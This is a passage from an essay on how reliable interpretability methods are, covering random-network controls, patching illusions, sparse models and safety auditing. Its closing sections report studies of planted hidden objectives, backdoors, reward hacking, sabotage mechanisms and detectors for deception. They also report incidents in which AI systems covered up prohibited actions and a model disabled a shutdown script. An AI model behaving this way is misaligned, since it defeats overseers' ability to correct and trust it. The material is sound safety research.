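If 3 of 100 random networks do as well as the trained one, $p$ is 4/101, or about 0.04.

Comparing the probes with probes on randomised networks changed the conclusions considerably. Probes for sentiment did much better than chance in every layer of the trained BERT, but they were not statistically distinguishable from probes on 100 random versions of it in any layer. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers did better than the random networks. In a third experiment, probes predicted the coordinates of places from the activations of a small Pythia model. The word embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation. When the embeddings were kept and the later blocks randomised, probes on the last layer explained about 38%, and the last layers of the trained model did clearly better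 than that.

If a probe does no better on a trained network than on a random one, this undermines the claim that the trained network learned to compute sentiment, because the probe could have succeeded even if the network had learned nothing. A random network still passes on some trace of which words a review contains, and a probe can learn from that trace that "awful" is a bad sign. The trained network may still contain the information the probe was looking for.

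Dictionaries can produce the same kind of false positive. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. They had a language model describe what activated each latent, then tested whether it could use the description to tell if the words highlighted in a text were the ones that activated the latent. At the largest model size, the scores for trained and random networks largely overlapped. The scores fell almost to chance only when they gave a token a new random embedding each time it appeared.

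One reason may be that text is already sparse, since any passage contains only a few of the possible words. Suppose an input vector is a sparse sum of word directions, $x = Dz$, where most entries of $z$ are zero. After a random matrix $W$ acts on it, the result is

$$Wx = (WD)z,$$

which is a sparse sum with the same entries and new directions. An SAE can therefore find a latent for a particular word in a network that has never been trained. Heap and colleagues show in toy models that random networks may even make their inputs look sparser, but leave open which effect explains their results.

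Heap and colleagues did find a difference that the scores had missed. In later layers, latents from trained models responded to a wider variety of tokens, as we would expect of more abstract features, while latents from random networks mostly responded to one token or a few. The description scores also separated trained from random networks better in the smaller models. The researchers conclude that high average scores are not enough to show that SAEs have learned something from trained models, but they explicitly do not claim that SAEs learn nothing from them.

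This makes evidence from interventions more valuable. A random network has no useful behaviour to preserve or change, so if intervening on a latent reliably changes a trained model's answers in the expected way, the statistics of text alone cannot explain the effect.

### Patches that open a new path

Interventions can mislead too. Patching along a direction $v$ of length 1 replaces only the part of the activation $h$ that lies along $v$, using $h'$, the activation on another input:

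$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + (v\cdot h' - v\cdot h)\,v.$$

If the output changes as expected, it is tempting to conclude that the network uses $v$ to represent whatever differs between the inputs. Makelov and colleagues show that this can be wrong. In their example, a network with three neurons copies its input:

$$h = (x,\,0,\,x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3 = x.$$

Only the neuron $h_3$ contributes to the output. The neuron $h_1$ varies with the input but is not connected to the output, while $h_2$ is connected to the output but is always zero.

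Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along the direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, which does not involve $h_3$, changes the activation from $(1,0,1)$ to $(3,2,1)$. The output becomes $2\times2+1=5$, the same result as patching $h_3$. The patch takes the difference between the inputs from $h_1$ and transfers it to $h_2$, activating a path that the network never uses by itself.

Real MLPs have plenty of room for this. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes to only 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on the MLP's output. Makelov and colleagues searched one MLP layer for a direction that encoded the order of two names in a sentence-completion task like the one Sutter and colleagues later used. Earlier research had found this layer contributed very little to the task.

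Patching along the best direction in the MLP layer reduced the model's preference for the right name by 47% on average, but by only 13.5% once the researchers removed the part of the direction that could not affect the layer's output. Patching the entire layer slightly increased that preference, which is hard to reconcile with the layer carrying the information. By contrast, a direction in the residual stream passed the same checks. Patching along it was enough to make the model prefer the wrong name on average, and removing the equivalent part made little difference.

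The same effect may explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers that did not seem to store them, since Makelov and colleagues show that a simple edit to the weights can work much like a patch along one direction.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who had helped develop the search method, object to the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argue that Makelov and colleagues' test would also reject good explanations. In the three-neuron network, the obviously correct direction is $(0,0,1)$. Removing the part that cannot affect the output leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and patching with this vector moves the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of the correct 5.

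However, this calculation uses the remaining vector at its reduced length. If we rescale it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, the output reaches 5. Rescaling what remains of the misleading direction gives the same result, because the network has only one output and only one direction can affect it. The three-neuron network is therefore too simple to show whether the test works.

Wu and colleagues' second objection is that the patch changed GPT-2's actual answer in at most 4.2% of cases. They regard this as a failure to find any structure, and report accuracies of around 85% in their own work on another model. Makelov and colleagues had already defended their measure by arguing that several components contribute to the answer, so one that consistently removes about half of the preference is significant even if it seldom changes the answer alone.

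The two groups disagree more about terminology than about the facts. Wu and colleagues agree that such directions are common in MLPs, but think they reflect how the network really represents information. The patch is sufficient evidence that changing a direction changes the answer. To claim that the network normally uses that direction, researchers also need to show that the effect does not depend on activity that is usually absent.

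### Ruling out rival explanations

Leavitt and Morcos (2020) called for stricter tests in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*. They warned that relying on intuition had led to illusory progress, and used heat maps and single neurons as examples. Random networks are now an obvious control. They take little compute, and twenty random versions are enough for a p-value below 0.05. Other controls are narrower. Randomising one block tests whether a result depends on that block, and a partly trained model shows when in training the result appeared.

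These controls reduce false positives, but they do little to show that an explanation is the only one that fits. If a result is stronger than those from every random network, that rules out only the hypothesis that training made no difference. The 159 mappings that Méloux and colleagues found all fit a trained network that did compute XOR.

Testing more interventions is a better way to narrow the choice. If an explanation must predict the result of every intervention in a set, enlarging the set can rule out candidates but never add any. This is why forcing A and B to 1 settled the earlier example, and the adversarial removals of Braun and colleagues use the same principle. In a large network, though, nobody knows in advance which interventions would distinguish the remaining candidates, because backup paths may operate only in certain contexts.

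When the evidence does not decide between explanations, simplicity can help. It is a reason to prefer a linear mapping to one that could solve the task on its own, or a circuit of 20 neurons to one of 2,000. It is a less convincing reason to prefer one of two quite different algorithms when the other needs only one more neuron. Training does not necessarily favour the explanation that people find simplest, so researchers who rely on simplicity are making an assumption about the network and need to state it.

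Another response is that having several explanations is often harmless. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics and get identical predictions. We can describe a model as finding a state's capital or as a set of neurons that influence one another, and both descriptions may be true. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, observe that the field has no precise notion of a valid interpretation, and instead study how to tell whether two models share an interpretation.

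But Méloux and colleagues deliberately compared explanations at the same level of description and with the same purpose. One neuron cannot be both the OR gate and the AND gate in the same account of XOR. So Premise 5 holds for the tests researchers use most often, at least in small networks. There is much less support for the claim that no practical set of tests could decide between the explanations, since a few extra interventions were enough in the simplest cases.

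How much a remaining ambiguity matters depends on what someone plans to do with the explanation. In the network that computes "A or B", a circuit containing only A is good enough to predict the output on ordinary inputs. But deleting A would not stop the behaviour, because B would still produce it.

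## Dense and sparse networks compared

The network that computes "A or B" has only four connections, yet two different circuits predict its ordinary outputs equally well. Density therefore can't cause every problem with post-hoc explanations. It may still cause some, such as neurons with several meanings and circuits that share weights. To find out, researchers have trained networks with very few connections and compared them with dense ones.

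### The case for interpretability by design

In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people should base high-stakes decisions on models that are interpretable by design, and stop relying on explanations of black boxes. An explanation that matched the black box on every input could replace it. If an explanation matches on only 90% of inputs, it is wrong about the other 10%, and the user does not know which ones. Rudin also denied that interpretable models have to be less accurate. When the input variables are already meaningful, such as age and number of previous offences, a short list of rules often predicts as well as a complicated model. One such list predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that American courts use.

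Only part of this applies to language models. A description that matched a language model exactly would still be useful, just as source code is useful to someone who already has the compiled program. Text also lacks the meaningful columns of tabular data, and no list of rules comes close to what a modern language model can do, so discarding the black box would mean giving up its abilities. The realistic version of Rudin's proposal is to constrain training so that the network is easier to explain.

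Also in 2019, Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved that nobody can learn a disentangled representation from unlabelled data without building in some assumption. In a disentangled representation, each independent cause of variation in the data, such as an object's colour or position, has its own coordinate. Suppose that a vector $z$ of two or more independent causes generates the data. The theorem states that infinitely many invertible functions $f$ give $f(z)$ exactly the same distribution as $z$, while

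$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial z_j} \neq 0 \quad\text{for all } i \text{ and } j$$

almost everywhere. Every coordinate of $f(z)$ then mixes all the causes, and someone who sees only the data cannot tell whether $z$ or $f(z)$ produced them. For example, if $z_1$ and $z_2$ are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, so are $(z_1+z_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(z_1-z_2)/\sqrt2$.

Interpretability researchers have more than the data, because they can see where a network's nonlinearities act and can intervene on its activations. If they also assume that the causes are usually zero and mix linearly, they can detect the rotation in the example, because one active cause would activate both of the new coordinates. SAEs rely on an assumption of this kind, but it may be false of the network being explained. *Sparse or Dense?* (2026) counts how many connections between components a language model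 needs to produce nearly the same output on a given input, and finds no evidence that sparse computation is pervasive. The models needed more connections for rare words and fewer as the context grew.

The theorem shows that an assumption is necessary, but not whether to build it into the tool or the network. One clear advantage of building it into the network is that training can make it true.

### Keeping most weights at zero

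Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small, sparse transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The zeroed weights still received updates, so a connection could return if its next update was large enough. They gradually reduced the number of nonzero weights over the first half of training, leaving about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. They also allowed only about a quarter of the activations at each point to be nonzero.

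In a sparse network, a neuron that reads only a few coordinates of the residual stream cannot easily use a concept spread over hundreds of them, which creates pressure during training to keep each concept in a few coordinates. Single coordinates can also acquire meanings, because rotating the stream would replace the zeros in the sparse weights with other values. A dense network has no such zeros to preserve, so its stream can be rotated, and its weights adjusted to match, without changing what it computes.

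To find circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. They then searched for the smallest set of nodes that could do each task, where a node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a single coordinate that a block reads or writes. Node $i$ has a switch $m_i$, which is 1 if the node stays and 0 if the researchers freeze it at its average activation $\bar x_i$:

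$$x_i' = m_i x_i + (1-m_i)\,\bar x_i, \qquad \text{minimise}\quad L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\sum_i m_i.$$

The search usually aimed for a task loss of 0.15 nats, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right continuation.

### Two circuits

The clearest circuit decides whether to close a string with a single or a double quote. It has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first MLP, one neuron is positive after either kind of opening quote, so it detects that a string has begun. A second neuron is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key $k_j$ and the second's as its value $v_j$, with a constant query $q$ at the last token:

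$$\text{output} = \sum_j \frac{e^{q k_j}}{\sum_l e^{q k_l}}\; v_j.$$

Suppose $qk_j$ is 8 at the opening quote and 0 at each of 20 other tokens. The opening quote then receives 99% of the attention, so the output is close to the opening quote's value, $v_j$. The sign of $v_j$ determines which closing quote the model predicts.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the detector's signal over the context, and checks whether the average is above a threshold. The average falls as the context grows, so it should be possible to fool the model into misclassifying a nested list as flat by making the list long. Two opening brackets among 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, but two among 80 tokens give 0.025, which is less than the 0.05 from one bracket among 20.

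Gao and colleagues confirmed that the unpruned model makes this mistake, and that dense models of similar ability make it too. They also caused the opposite mistake by putting an unmatched opening bracket in a code comment. These predictions are better evidence than a low task loss because they concern the unpruned model and inputs not used to find the circuit.

Gao and colleagues interpreted circuits by hand for only three tasks, and each circuit took about a day. The main parts of the quote circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, 9 of which the circuit uses. The parts of the bracket circuit have 283 such connections, and components that the simplified description omits have another 1,217. They doubt that anyone could easily trace the bracket circuit without already knowing the task.

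### Smaller circuits at a high price

Circuits in a sparse model were, on average across the tasks, about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with a similar loss on ordinary code. Deleting a circuit's nodes from the complete model badly damaged performance on the task, so the nodes were necessary as well as sufficient.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of equal ability, both to train and to run, partly because AI chips multiply matrices in solid blocks. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second in the units built for this, and about 60 trillion in its other units. Better software would help, but Gao and colleagues argue that even purpose-built chips could not eliminate the difference, because they would have to route every nonzero weight separately.

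For a model with a fixed total number of parameters, forcing more of them to zero makes its circuits smaller and its predictions worse. Adding parameters while keeping the number of nonzero ones fixed makes the circuits smaller and improves the predictions. Gao and colleagues could not keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters, roughly a thousandth of the number in Llama-3.1-70B. Barez and colleagues still describe this limit as a challenge in their November 2026 survey. Gao and colleagues do not expect to train frontier models this way. They hope to reach the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and to find circuit patterns there that also occur in dense models.

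They also tried connecting a sparse model to an existing dense one through "bridges", which translate activations between the two before every block. They trained the sparse model and the bridges together, partly by running hybrids that start in one model and finish in the other. The hybrids had to make the same predictions as the dense model.

In one test, researchers changed the sparse model's quote-type signal from double to single and used a bridge to translate the change into the dense model's activations. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, showed a weaker effect. The tests show that the translated directions influence the dense model, but not that the dense model uses the same circuit as the sparse one. A bridge is in effect a sparse autoencoder whose latents are the sparse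 model's activations, so it could translate between two quite different computations.

### Readable circuits that are not faithful

Gao and colleagues concede that their circuits are not fully faithful. A stricter test, causal scrubbing, would replace a supposedly irrelevant node with any value it takes on ordinary text, and swap any two values that the explanation treats as equivalent. Their circuits do not reliably pass, and even the first step was much harder to pass than a test that freezes nodes at their averages.

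In 2026, a researcher replicated the work with small models trained on simple stories and found more serious problems. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two tasks that involve matching a pronoun to a name, but only some had smaller circuits on a third task, predicting question marks. The circuits also looked readable, but several experiments suggested that they misrepresented the models.

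In the first experiment, the researcher searched for a circuit that followed a nonsense rule, which was to output "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name where the sentence called for a pronoun. About 30 nodes were enough for more than 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for the real pronoun task. The model had no reason to learn the nonsense rule, so the search must have assembled the circuit from parts with other purposes. Many combinations are available, since 10,000 nodes contain about $3\times10^{33}$ different sets of ten.

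Pruning also changed how the remaining parts worked. In the full model, one attention head attended from the end of the sentence to the name. In the pruned model, it attended equally to every token and still succeeded, because the only value nodes left responded to names. Another node distinguished questions from statements only after pruning.

The last experiment used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "him". The sentences used for pruning always had one male and one female name, so a circuit could choose the pronoun by matching the gender of the first name or by taking the opposite gender to the second. Only the first rule works when both names have the same gender, and the full model gave the right pronoun about 81% of the time on such sentences. Of 100 pruning runs with different random seeds, 77 reached the target loss, but many of these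 found only the second rule and failed almost completely on the same-gender sentences.

These results count against the pruning method rather than sparse training. They also don't transfer directly to OpenAI's circuits, because the replication mostly set removed nodes to zero. Freezing removed nodes at their average values may be more faithful, but the circuit for the simple pronoun task then needed about 100 nodes. The bracket circuit has independent support from its successful predictions. The 16-fold difference in size has less independent support because it depends on automatic pruning across all 20 tasks. To check this difference, researchers would have to repeat the comparison with a stricter test, such as the adversarial removals used in parameter decomposition.

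### Explaining one weight at a time

The rules that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested describe where in ordinary text a single weight matters, so they don't depend on pruning. Let $L_0$ be the intact model's loss, $L_\varnothing$ the loss without the weight, and $L_r$ the loss when the weight works only where a rule $r$ applies. The share of the weight's effect that the rule recovers is

$$1-\frac{L_r-L_0}{L_\varnothing-L_0}.$$

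A rule must recover the required three quarters and also be specific. Restoring the weight only where the rule does not apply must recover no more than a quarter. The rule must also apply to no more than half of the text, since a rule that always applied would recover everything. One weight in OpenAI's sparse model passes easily with a rule that covers only the words "import" and "from".

The table gives the percentage of sampled nonzero weights that passed on the text used to write the rule, on one new sample, and reliably across ten new samples.

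| Model | Same text | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Dense, general text (Pythia 70M) | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The two story models from the replication provide the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training text. Python is more regular than English, which may help the first model. The rates also vary by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model writes the rules, but the order of the four models stays the same.

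The percentages understate the difference because the sparse story model keeps about 2% of its weights, so the dense one has roughly 50 times as many to explain. For every 90 weights that remain unexplained in the sparse model, about 4,900 remain unexplained in the dense one.

Explaining weights can also refine the description of a neuron. One neuron in OpenAI's model detects numbers and has nine nonzero input weights, some of which respond to single digits and others to two- or three-digit numbers. But most of the rules concern one token or its neighbours, and none can express a condition such as "inside an open string", which the quote circuit has to track.

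### Few active neurons instead of few weights

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) left the weights dense and limited how many neurons could be active at once. Their main model has five layers and was trained on short children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, but only the 8 most active affect any one token.

Researchers had a language model describe 100 neurons in a sparse network and use the descriptions to predict which new passages would activate them. Its predictions were right 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was 61% for a dense network with the same loss and 67% for one with the same number of neurons. Most of the improvement therefore came from sparsity rather than width.

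This kind of sparsity seems to require a much smaller increase in model size. Korznikov and colleagues estimate from 35 small models that an MLP needs to be only about 2.3 times as wide to keep the same loss when the number of active neurons is reduced from 64 to 8. Nobody knows whether the estimate holds for large models. The connections between neurons also remain dense.

The researchers also trained an ordinary dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers. Each dense neuron combined about 150 sparse ones. One dense neuron mixed body parts that follow "own", verbs that follow "they", and expressions of time. This is direct evidence that compressing a sparse layer can produce polysemantic neurons. The result may not hold for ordinary training, though, because the dense layer had to copy features that another network had already learned. A dense network that learns its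 own features could form broader concepts instead, as Cammarata reports for small image classifiers.

The sparse model is also an unusually fair test of learned dictionaries, because each MLP output is exactly a sum of eight neuron vectors, which matches the assumption behind SAEs. Even so, the cosine similarity between each true vector and its closest SAE latent averaged only 0.47, compared with 0.71 for a transcoder. A post-hoc tool can therefore miss a network's units even when its assumption of sparsity is correct.

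### An interpretable model with eight billion parameters

The company Guide Labs has built a much larger model, Steerling-8B, without making its weights sparse. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes the design. An ordinary transformer produces a vector $h$, and a final module splits it into labelled concepts $\hat k$, unlabelled concepts $\hat u$ and a remainder $\varepsilon$. The score of token $y$ is then

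$$W_y\cdot h = W_y\cdot\hat k + W_y\cdot\hat u + W_y\cdot\varepsilon.$$

The equation shows exactly how much each concept contributed to the score, but it would hold for any $\hat k$ and $\hat u$ because $\varepsilon$ is defined as the remainder. The labels are meaningful only if training has made them accurate. Training therefore rewards the module for predicting which concepts appear in a passage, and randomly removes $\varepsilon$ so that the model cannot depend on it.

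Guide Labs' announcement, *Steerling-8B*, reports that over 84% of the contribution to the model's predictions comes from its concept module. It also reports better average benchmark results than Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek 7B, both from 2023, with less training compute. Interpretability at this level therefore reduces efficiency far less than sparse weights do, but it covers only the last step of the prediction. The module might show that a concept for medical emergencies raised the score of "hospital", but not how the dense transformer beneath it detected an emergency.

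An independent test of Steerling-8B gave discouraging results. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked the model to identify patients who needed urgent care. It recognised 47 of 132 dangerous cases written by a physician and missed the other 85. The researchers then adjusted the 20 concepts most closely associated with each type of danger. Their best simple adjustment corrected 17 of the missed cases but turned 25 correct answers into errors. Adjusting random concepts corrected 26 and introduced 29 errors. The difference between the two adjustments was not statistically significant.

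The test was hard for this model because Guide Labs had released only a base version, which had not been trained to follow instructions. Basu and colleagues also judged its free-text answers by searching for keywords. Still, if the labelled concepts controlled these decisions, adjusting the relevant ones should have worked better than adjusting random ones. On Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary dense model, a steering vector corrected 19 of 79 missed cases and made only 4 of 65 correct ones wrong, although the researchers had calculated the vector from the same cases.

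### What sparsity makes easier to check

Density accounts for part of the difficulty of interpreting networks. In both the story models and the comparison by Korznikov and colleagues, sparsity alone made networks much more readable, at least when they were small. Other changes can also make neurons readable, as happened when Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with a newer architecture.

Circuits found in sparse models can still be unfaithful. In any network with enough parts to choose from, a search can find a circuit that reproduces a behaviour for the wrong reasons, and sparse models still have thousands of parts. Sparsity does make it easier to check a circuit thoroughly. The main parts of the quote circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so a researcher can examine the 32 that the circuit leaves out. In a dense model with the 2,048 coordinates typical of these experiments,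 the same parts would have about 16,000 connections.

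## What this means for safety uses

Nobody knows how to train a frontier model with sparse weights, so safety teams have to work with dense networks. Premise 6 of the fragility argument is that these teams need more reliability than post-hoc explanations can provide. Whether that is true depends on what a team wants to claim about a model after inspecting it.

### Four kinds of claim

An interpretability finding needs the least evidence when it is used only as a lead, a sign that something inside the model looks odd and is worth checking. For example, if a latent for flattery is active whenever a model discusses its developer, an auditor can read those answers closely. If nothing is wrong with them, the auditor has lost only some time.

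A detector flags cases of a particular kind, such as conversations in which someone is trying to build a weapon. Its users need to know how often it misses a real case and how often it raises a false alarm, but not how it works.

An incident explanation gives the cause of one action, such as an agent deleting files it was told to keep. It has to be faithful for that input and close variations of it, but it doesn't have to cover anything else the model does.

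An assurance is a claim that something is absent, for example that no mechanism in the model would lead it to sabotage its users. The claim covers every input, including those nobody has tried.

| Claim | What it has to get right | Main threats |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | Something worth checking, often enough | Incomplete tools (premise 4) |
| Detector | Error rates on the cases it will meet | Superposition and polysemantic neurons (1 and 2) |
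| Incident explanation | The cause of one action | Shared weights, incomplete tools and rival explanations (3, 4 and 5) |
| Assurance | Every relevant mechanism, on every input | All of these, above all incomplete tools |

Incomplete tools cause auditors to miss leads, but they don't make the leads auditors find less useful. Rival explanations hardly matter for a detector, because if ten directions all separate harmful requests from harmless ones, the detector can use any of them. Interference and a neuron's secondary meanings matter more, since both produce false readings.

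Competing explanations of a model's action are a serious problem in an incident investigation, because they can require different repairs. Shared weights make it harder to choose between them. Removing the suspected part to test an explanation may also disturb other circuits, or later layers may compensate for the loss.

The University of Oxford's *Survey explores how understanding AI could help make it safer* (2026) summarises five criteria that Barez and colleagues propose for judging explanations: how accurately an explanation identifies the processes behind a behaviour, how completely it explains them, whether the findings stay consistent, whether tests can verify them, and how easily people can understand them. An incomplete explanation can still be valuable as a lead, provided someone can test it, but it is worth much less as an assurance of safety.

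### One input in a million

Suppose an explanation correctly predicts what a model does on 99% of ordinary inputs, and the model contains a sabotage mechanism that is active on one input in a million. The explanation is wrong about 10,000 of every million inputs, at most one of which involves sabotage. Missing the mechanism entirely therefore lowers the explanation's score by at most 0.0001 percentage points. Even an explanation with 99.99% accuracy is wrong about 100 inputs per million, and the sabotage could easily be among them.

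Testing the model's behaviour at random runs into the same difficulty. If the mechanism is active on a fraction $p$ of inputs, the chance of meeting it at least once in $N$ tests is

$$1-(1-p)^N \approx 1-e^{-pN}.$$

If the sabotage mechanism runs on one request in a million ($p = 10^{-6}$), 10,000 tests have a 1% chance of triggering it at least once, and a million tests have a 63% chance. A 95% chance requires three million tests, and someone still has to recognise the sabotage when it happens. A model that handles a billion requests a day would run the mechanism about 1,000 times a day.

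Average loss is no more sensitive. If the mechanism costs the model 10 nats on one token in a million, it adds 0.00001 nats to the average. In their sparsity test, Tigges and colleagues counted a 2.9% rise in loss as modest. For a model with a loss of 2 nats, that rise is about 0.06 nats, roughly 6,000 times the mechanism's contribution. The activations they set to zero could have included such a mechanism without visibly changing the result. Their test wasn't meant to find one, but it shows why a good average score is weak evidence that no such mechanism exists.

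The main attraction of looking inside the model is that the weights implementing the mechanism are there even when it is inactive, so an auditor doesn't have to wait for it to appear by chance. But the auditor has to recognise the mechanism in the weights. By Cammarata's optimistic estimate, researchers do not yet understand 2–4% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, or tens of thousands of poles. As inneratom-ai found, the number of neurons that matter on each token rises with model size, so an exhaustive review is likely to become harder.

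### Searching for a planted objective

The best-known test of leads is an auditing game that Anthropic ran in 2025. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues taught a language model about errors supposedly made by reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. One supposed error was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the language model to exploit some of the errors, and it went on to exploit others that the training had never rewarded. It had acquired a general objective of doing whatever it believed reward models would score highly.

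Four teams investigated the model without knowing about this objective. Three discovered it, using SAEs, unusual prompts and searches through the training data. The team that failed could only send the model messages, without access to its weights or training data.

This is good evidence that wider access helps auditors. It is weaker evidence that interpretability helps, because the successful teams had the training data as well as the weights. Three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%. All the teams studied a model with something to find, so the game did not measure how often auditors would raise an alarm over a harmless one. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, an open-source replication of the model is now available, so others can make further attempts.

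Suppose, though, that audits really do find 75% of hidden objectives and never raise false alarms. If we think beforehand that a model has a 10% chance of having one, then after an audit that finds nothing, the chance is

$$\frac{0.10\times0.25}{0.10\times0.25+0.90} \approx 2.7\%.$$

That is a worthwhile reduction, but it is not an assurance. It also depends on accidental objectives being as easy to find as those researchers planted.

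Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, searched in a different way, by comparing each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. They tested this on models deliberately trained to have backdoors (behaviours that only a particular trigger sets off), emergent misalignment (general bad behaviour that results from training on a narrow bad behaviour) or subliminal learning (traits picked up from another model's seemingly unrelated output). The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours, and they also built methods that find them from the weights.

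Fine-tuning reportedly reuses functions that neurons already had. If this holds widely, auditors could describe a model's neurons once and reuse most of the descriptions for its later versions. However, comparing the model before and after fine-tuning will not reveal anything it learned earlier, because both versions contain it.

### Detectors and their error rates

Google DeepMind's interpretability team expected SAEs to make better detectors than ordinary probes. An ordinary probe can use any pattern that separates its training examples, including irrelevant ones such as tone or length. A probe limited to a few recognisable concepts should be less likely to use irrelevant patterns, and so work better on unfamiliar data.

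*Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025) compared ordinary linear probes with sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes at detecting harmful intent in prompts. The linear probes were nearly perfect, even on kinds of prompt absent from their training data. SAE probes with several latents did well on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, where they were expected to have the advantage. Training the SAE on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

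In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) conclude that SAEs are powerful for discovering things nobody was looking for, but that researchers who already know what they want to study do better to build a dataset and use it directly. They regret having spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error, because nobody knew how to tell from a given error what an SAE could do.

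Ordinary probes need labelled examples, which may not exist for a new kind of harm. Shone and Dunlap therefore tested single neurons as detectors without further training. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, using the passages that activate each neuron most, automated descriptions of it, and a readout of what it contributes to the output. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. So a safety team could use neurons as soon as it learns of a new danger, then switch to a probe once it has enough labelled examples to train one.

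Detectors for a model's own misconduct are harder to validate. One example is reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the grading rather than by doing the task. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes an internal signal that accompanies this behaviour, and probes built to detect it in real time. A detector only needs the signal to accompany the behaviour reliably. The title's claim that models "know" is about what the signal represents and needs separate evidence.

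How useful such a probe is depends on how common the behaviour is. Suppose one agent run in 1,000 involves reward hacking, and a probe catches 95% of these runs and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In 100,000 runs it flags 95 real cases and 999 runs without reward hacking, so only about 9% of its flags are correct. Suppose a slower, more expensive monitor then reads the flagged transcripts, catches 90% of the real cases, and has its own 1% false-alarm rate. It reads 1,094 transcripts rather than 100,000, and passes on about 86 real cases and 10 false ones. A detector with low precision can therefore be useful as a first stage, as long as the two stages make different kinds of mistakes.

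Measuring these rates requires many labelled examples. To give 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1% of cases, a detector must catch about 300 known cases in a row. Confirmed examples of spontaneous deception by a model are much rarer than examples of harmful requests, so researchers usually create them, and a detector may learn features found only in those created examples. Nanda and colleagues imagine a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It would do extremely well on a benchmark full of such admissions but fail to catch strategic deception.

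### Ordinary data and novel situations

An error rate applies only to data like the test data. testingthewaters objected to the neuron studies on the grounds that success on familiar text is weak evidence about unfamiliar situations, and the same objection therefore applies to probes and dictionaries. An explanation that succeeds on ordinary text covers the model's behaviour in familiar conditions, where behavioural tests are already most reliable.

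Besides jailbreaks and gibberish, testingthewaters would like to see results on "glitch tokens", unusual strings that make models behave erratically. The post also suggests testing texts that developers emphasise in training, such as system prompts and the constitutions that describe how a model should behave. It proposes that an explanation of the model's behaviour should be more informative than just reading the prompt. This is a good standard for safety uses, because an auditor can always read the prompt.

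Superposition gives a more specific reason to worry about unfamiliar situations. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, features that never occurred together in training received directions that interfere. A new situation may combine these features for the first time and make a probe give a false reading just when its users most need a correct one. Still, this is a reason to test detectors on unfamiliar data, and some pass, such as the ordinary probes for harmful intent, which remained accurate on new kinds of prompt. Researchers have to measure separately how far each detector's accuracy extends.

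Incident explanations are less exposed to the objection, because the novel situation has already happened and investigators can study it directly.

### Explaining what a model did

Investigators have had more incidents to work on in 2026. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people and systems and tried to cover up prohibited actions. Investigators often want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or which part of the context drove its decision, and Lindsey considers these natural questions for interpretability.

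His team has worked on several investigations of this kind, including one into an incident during cybersecurity testing by the UK AI Security Institute. If a model attacks a real system during a test, an obvious explanation is that it mistook the situation for a simulation. Investigators could check this by replaying the scenario and telling the model that the target is real.

If the model still attacked, that would count against the obvious explanation but wouldn't rule it out, because the model may not represent the prompt's claims as true. Investigators with a reliable probe for "this is a test" could check whether it was active before the attack, and whether suppressing what it detects makes attacks less frequent. Either result would narrow the possible explanations but still leave several.

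Some incidents can be explained without evidence from inside the model. Nanda and colleagues investigated a case in which Gemini 2.5 Pro seemed to resist being shut down. While solving a series of maths problems, the model learned that the computer would shut down before it had finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when told to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority over the problems, the model always complied.

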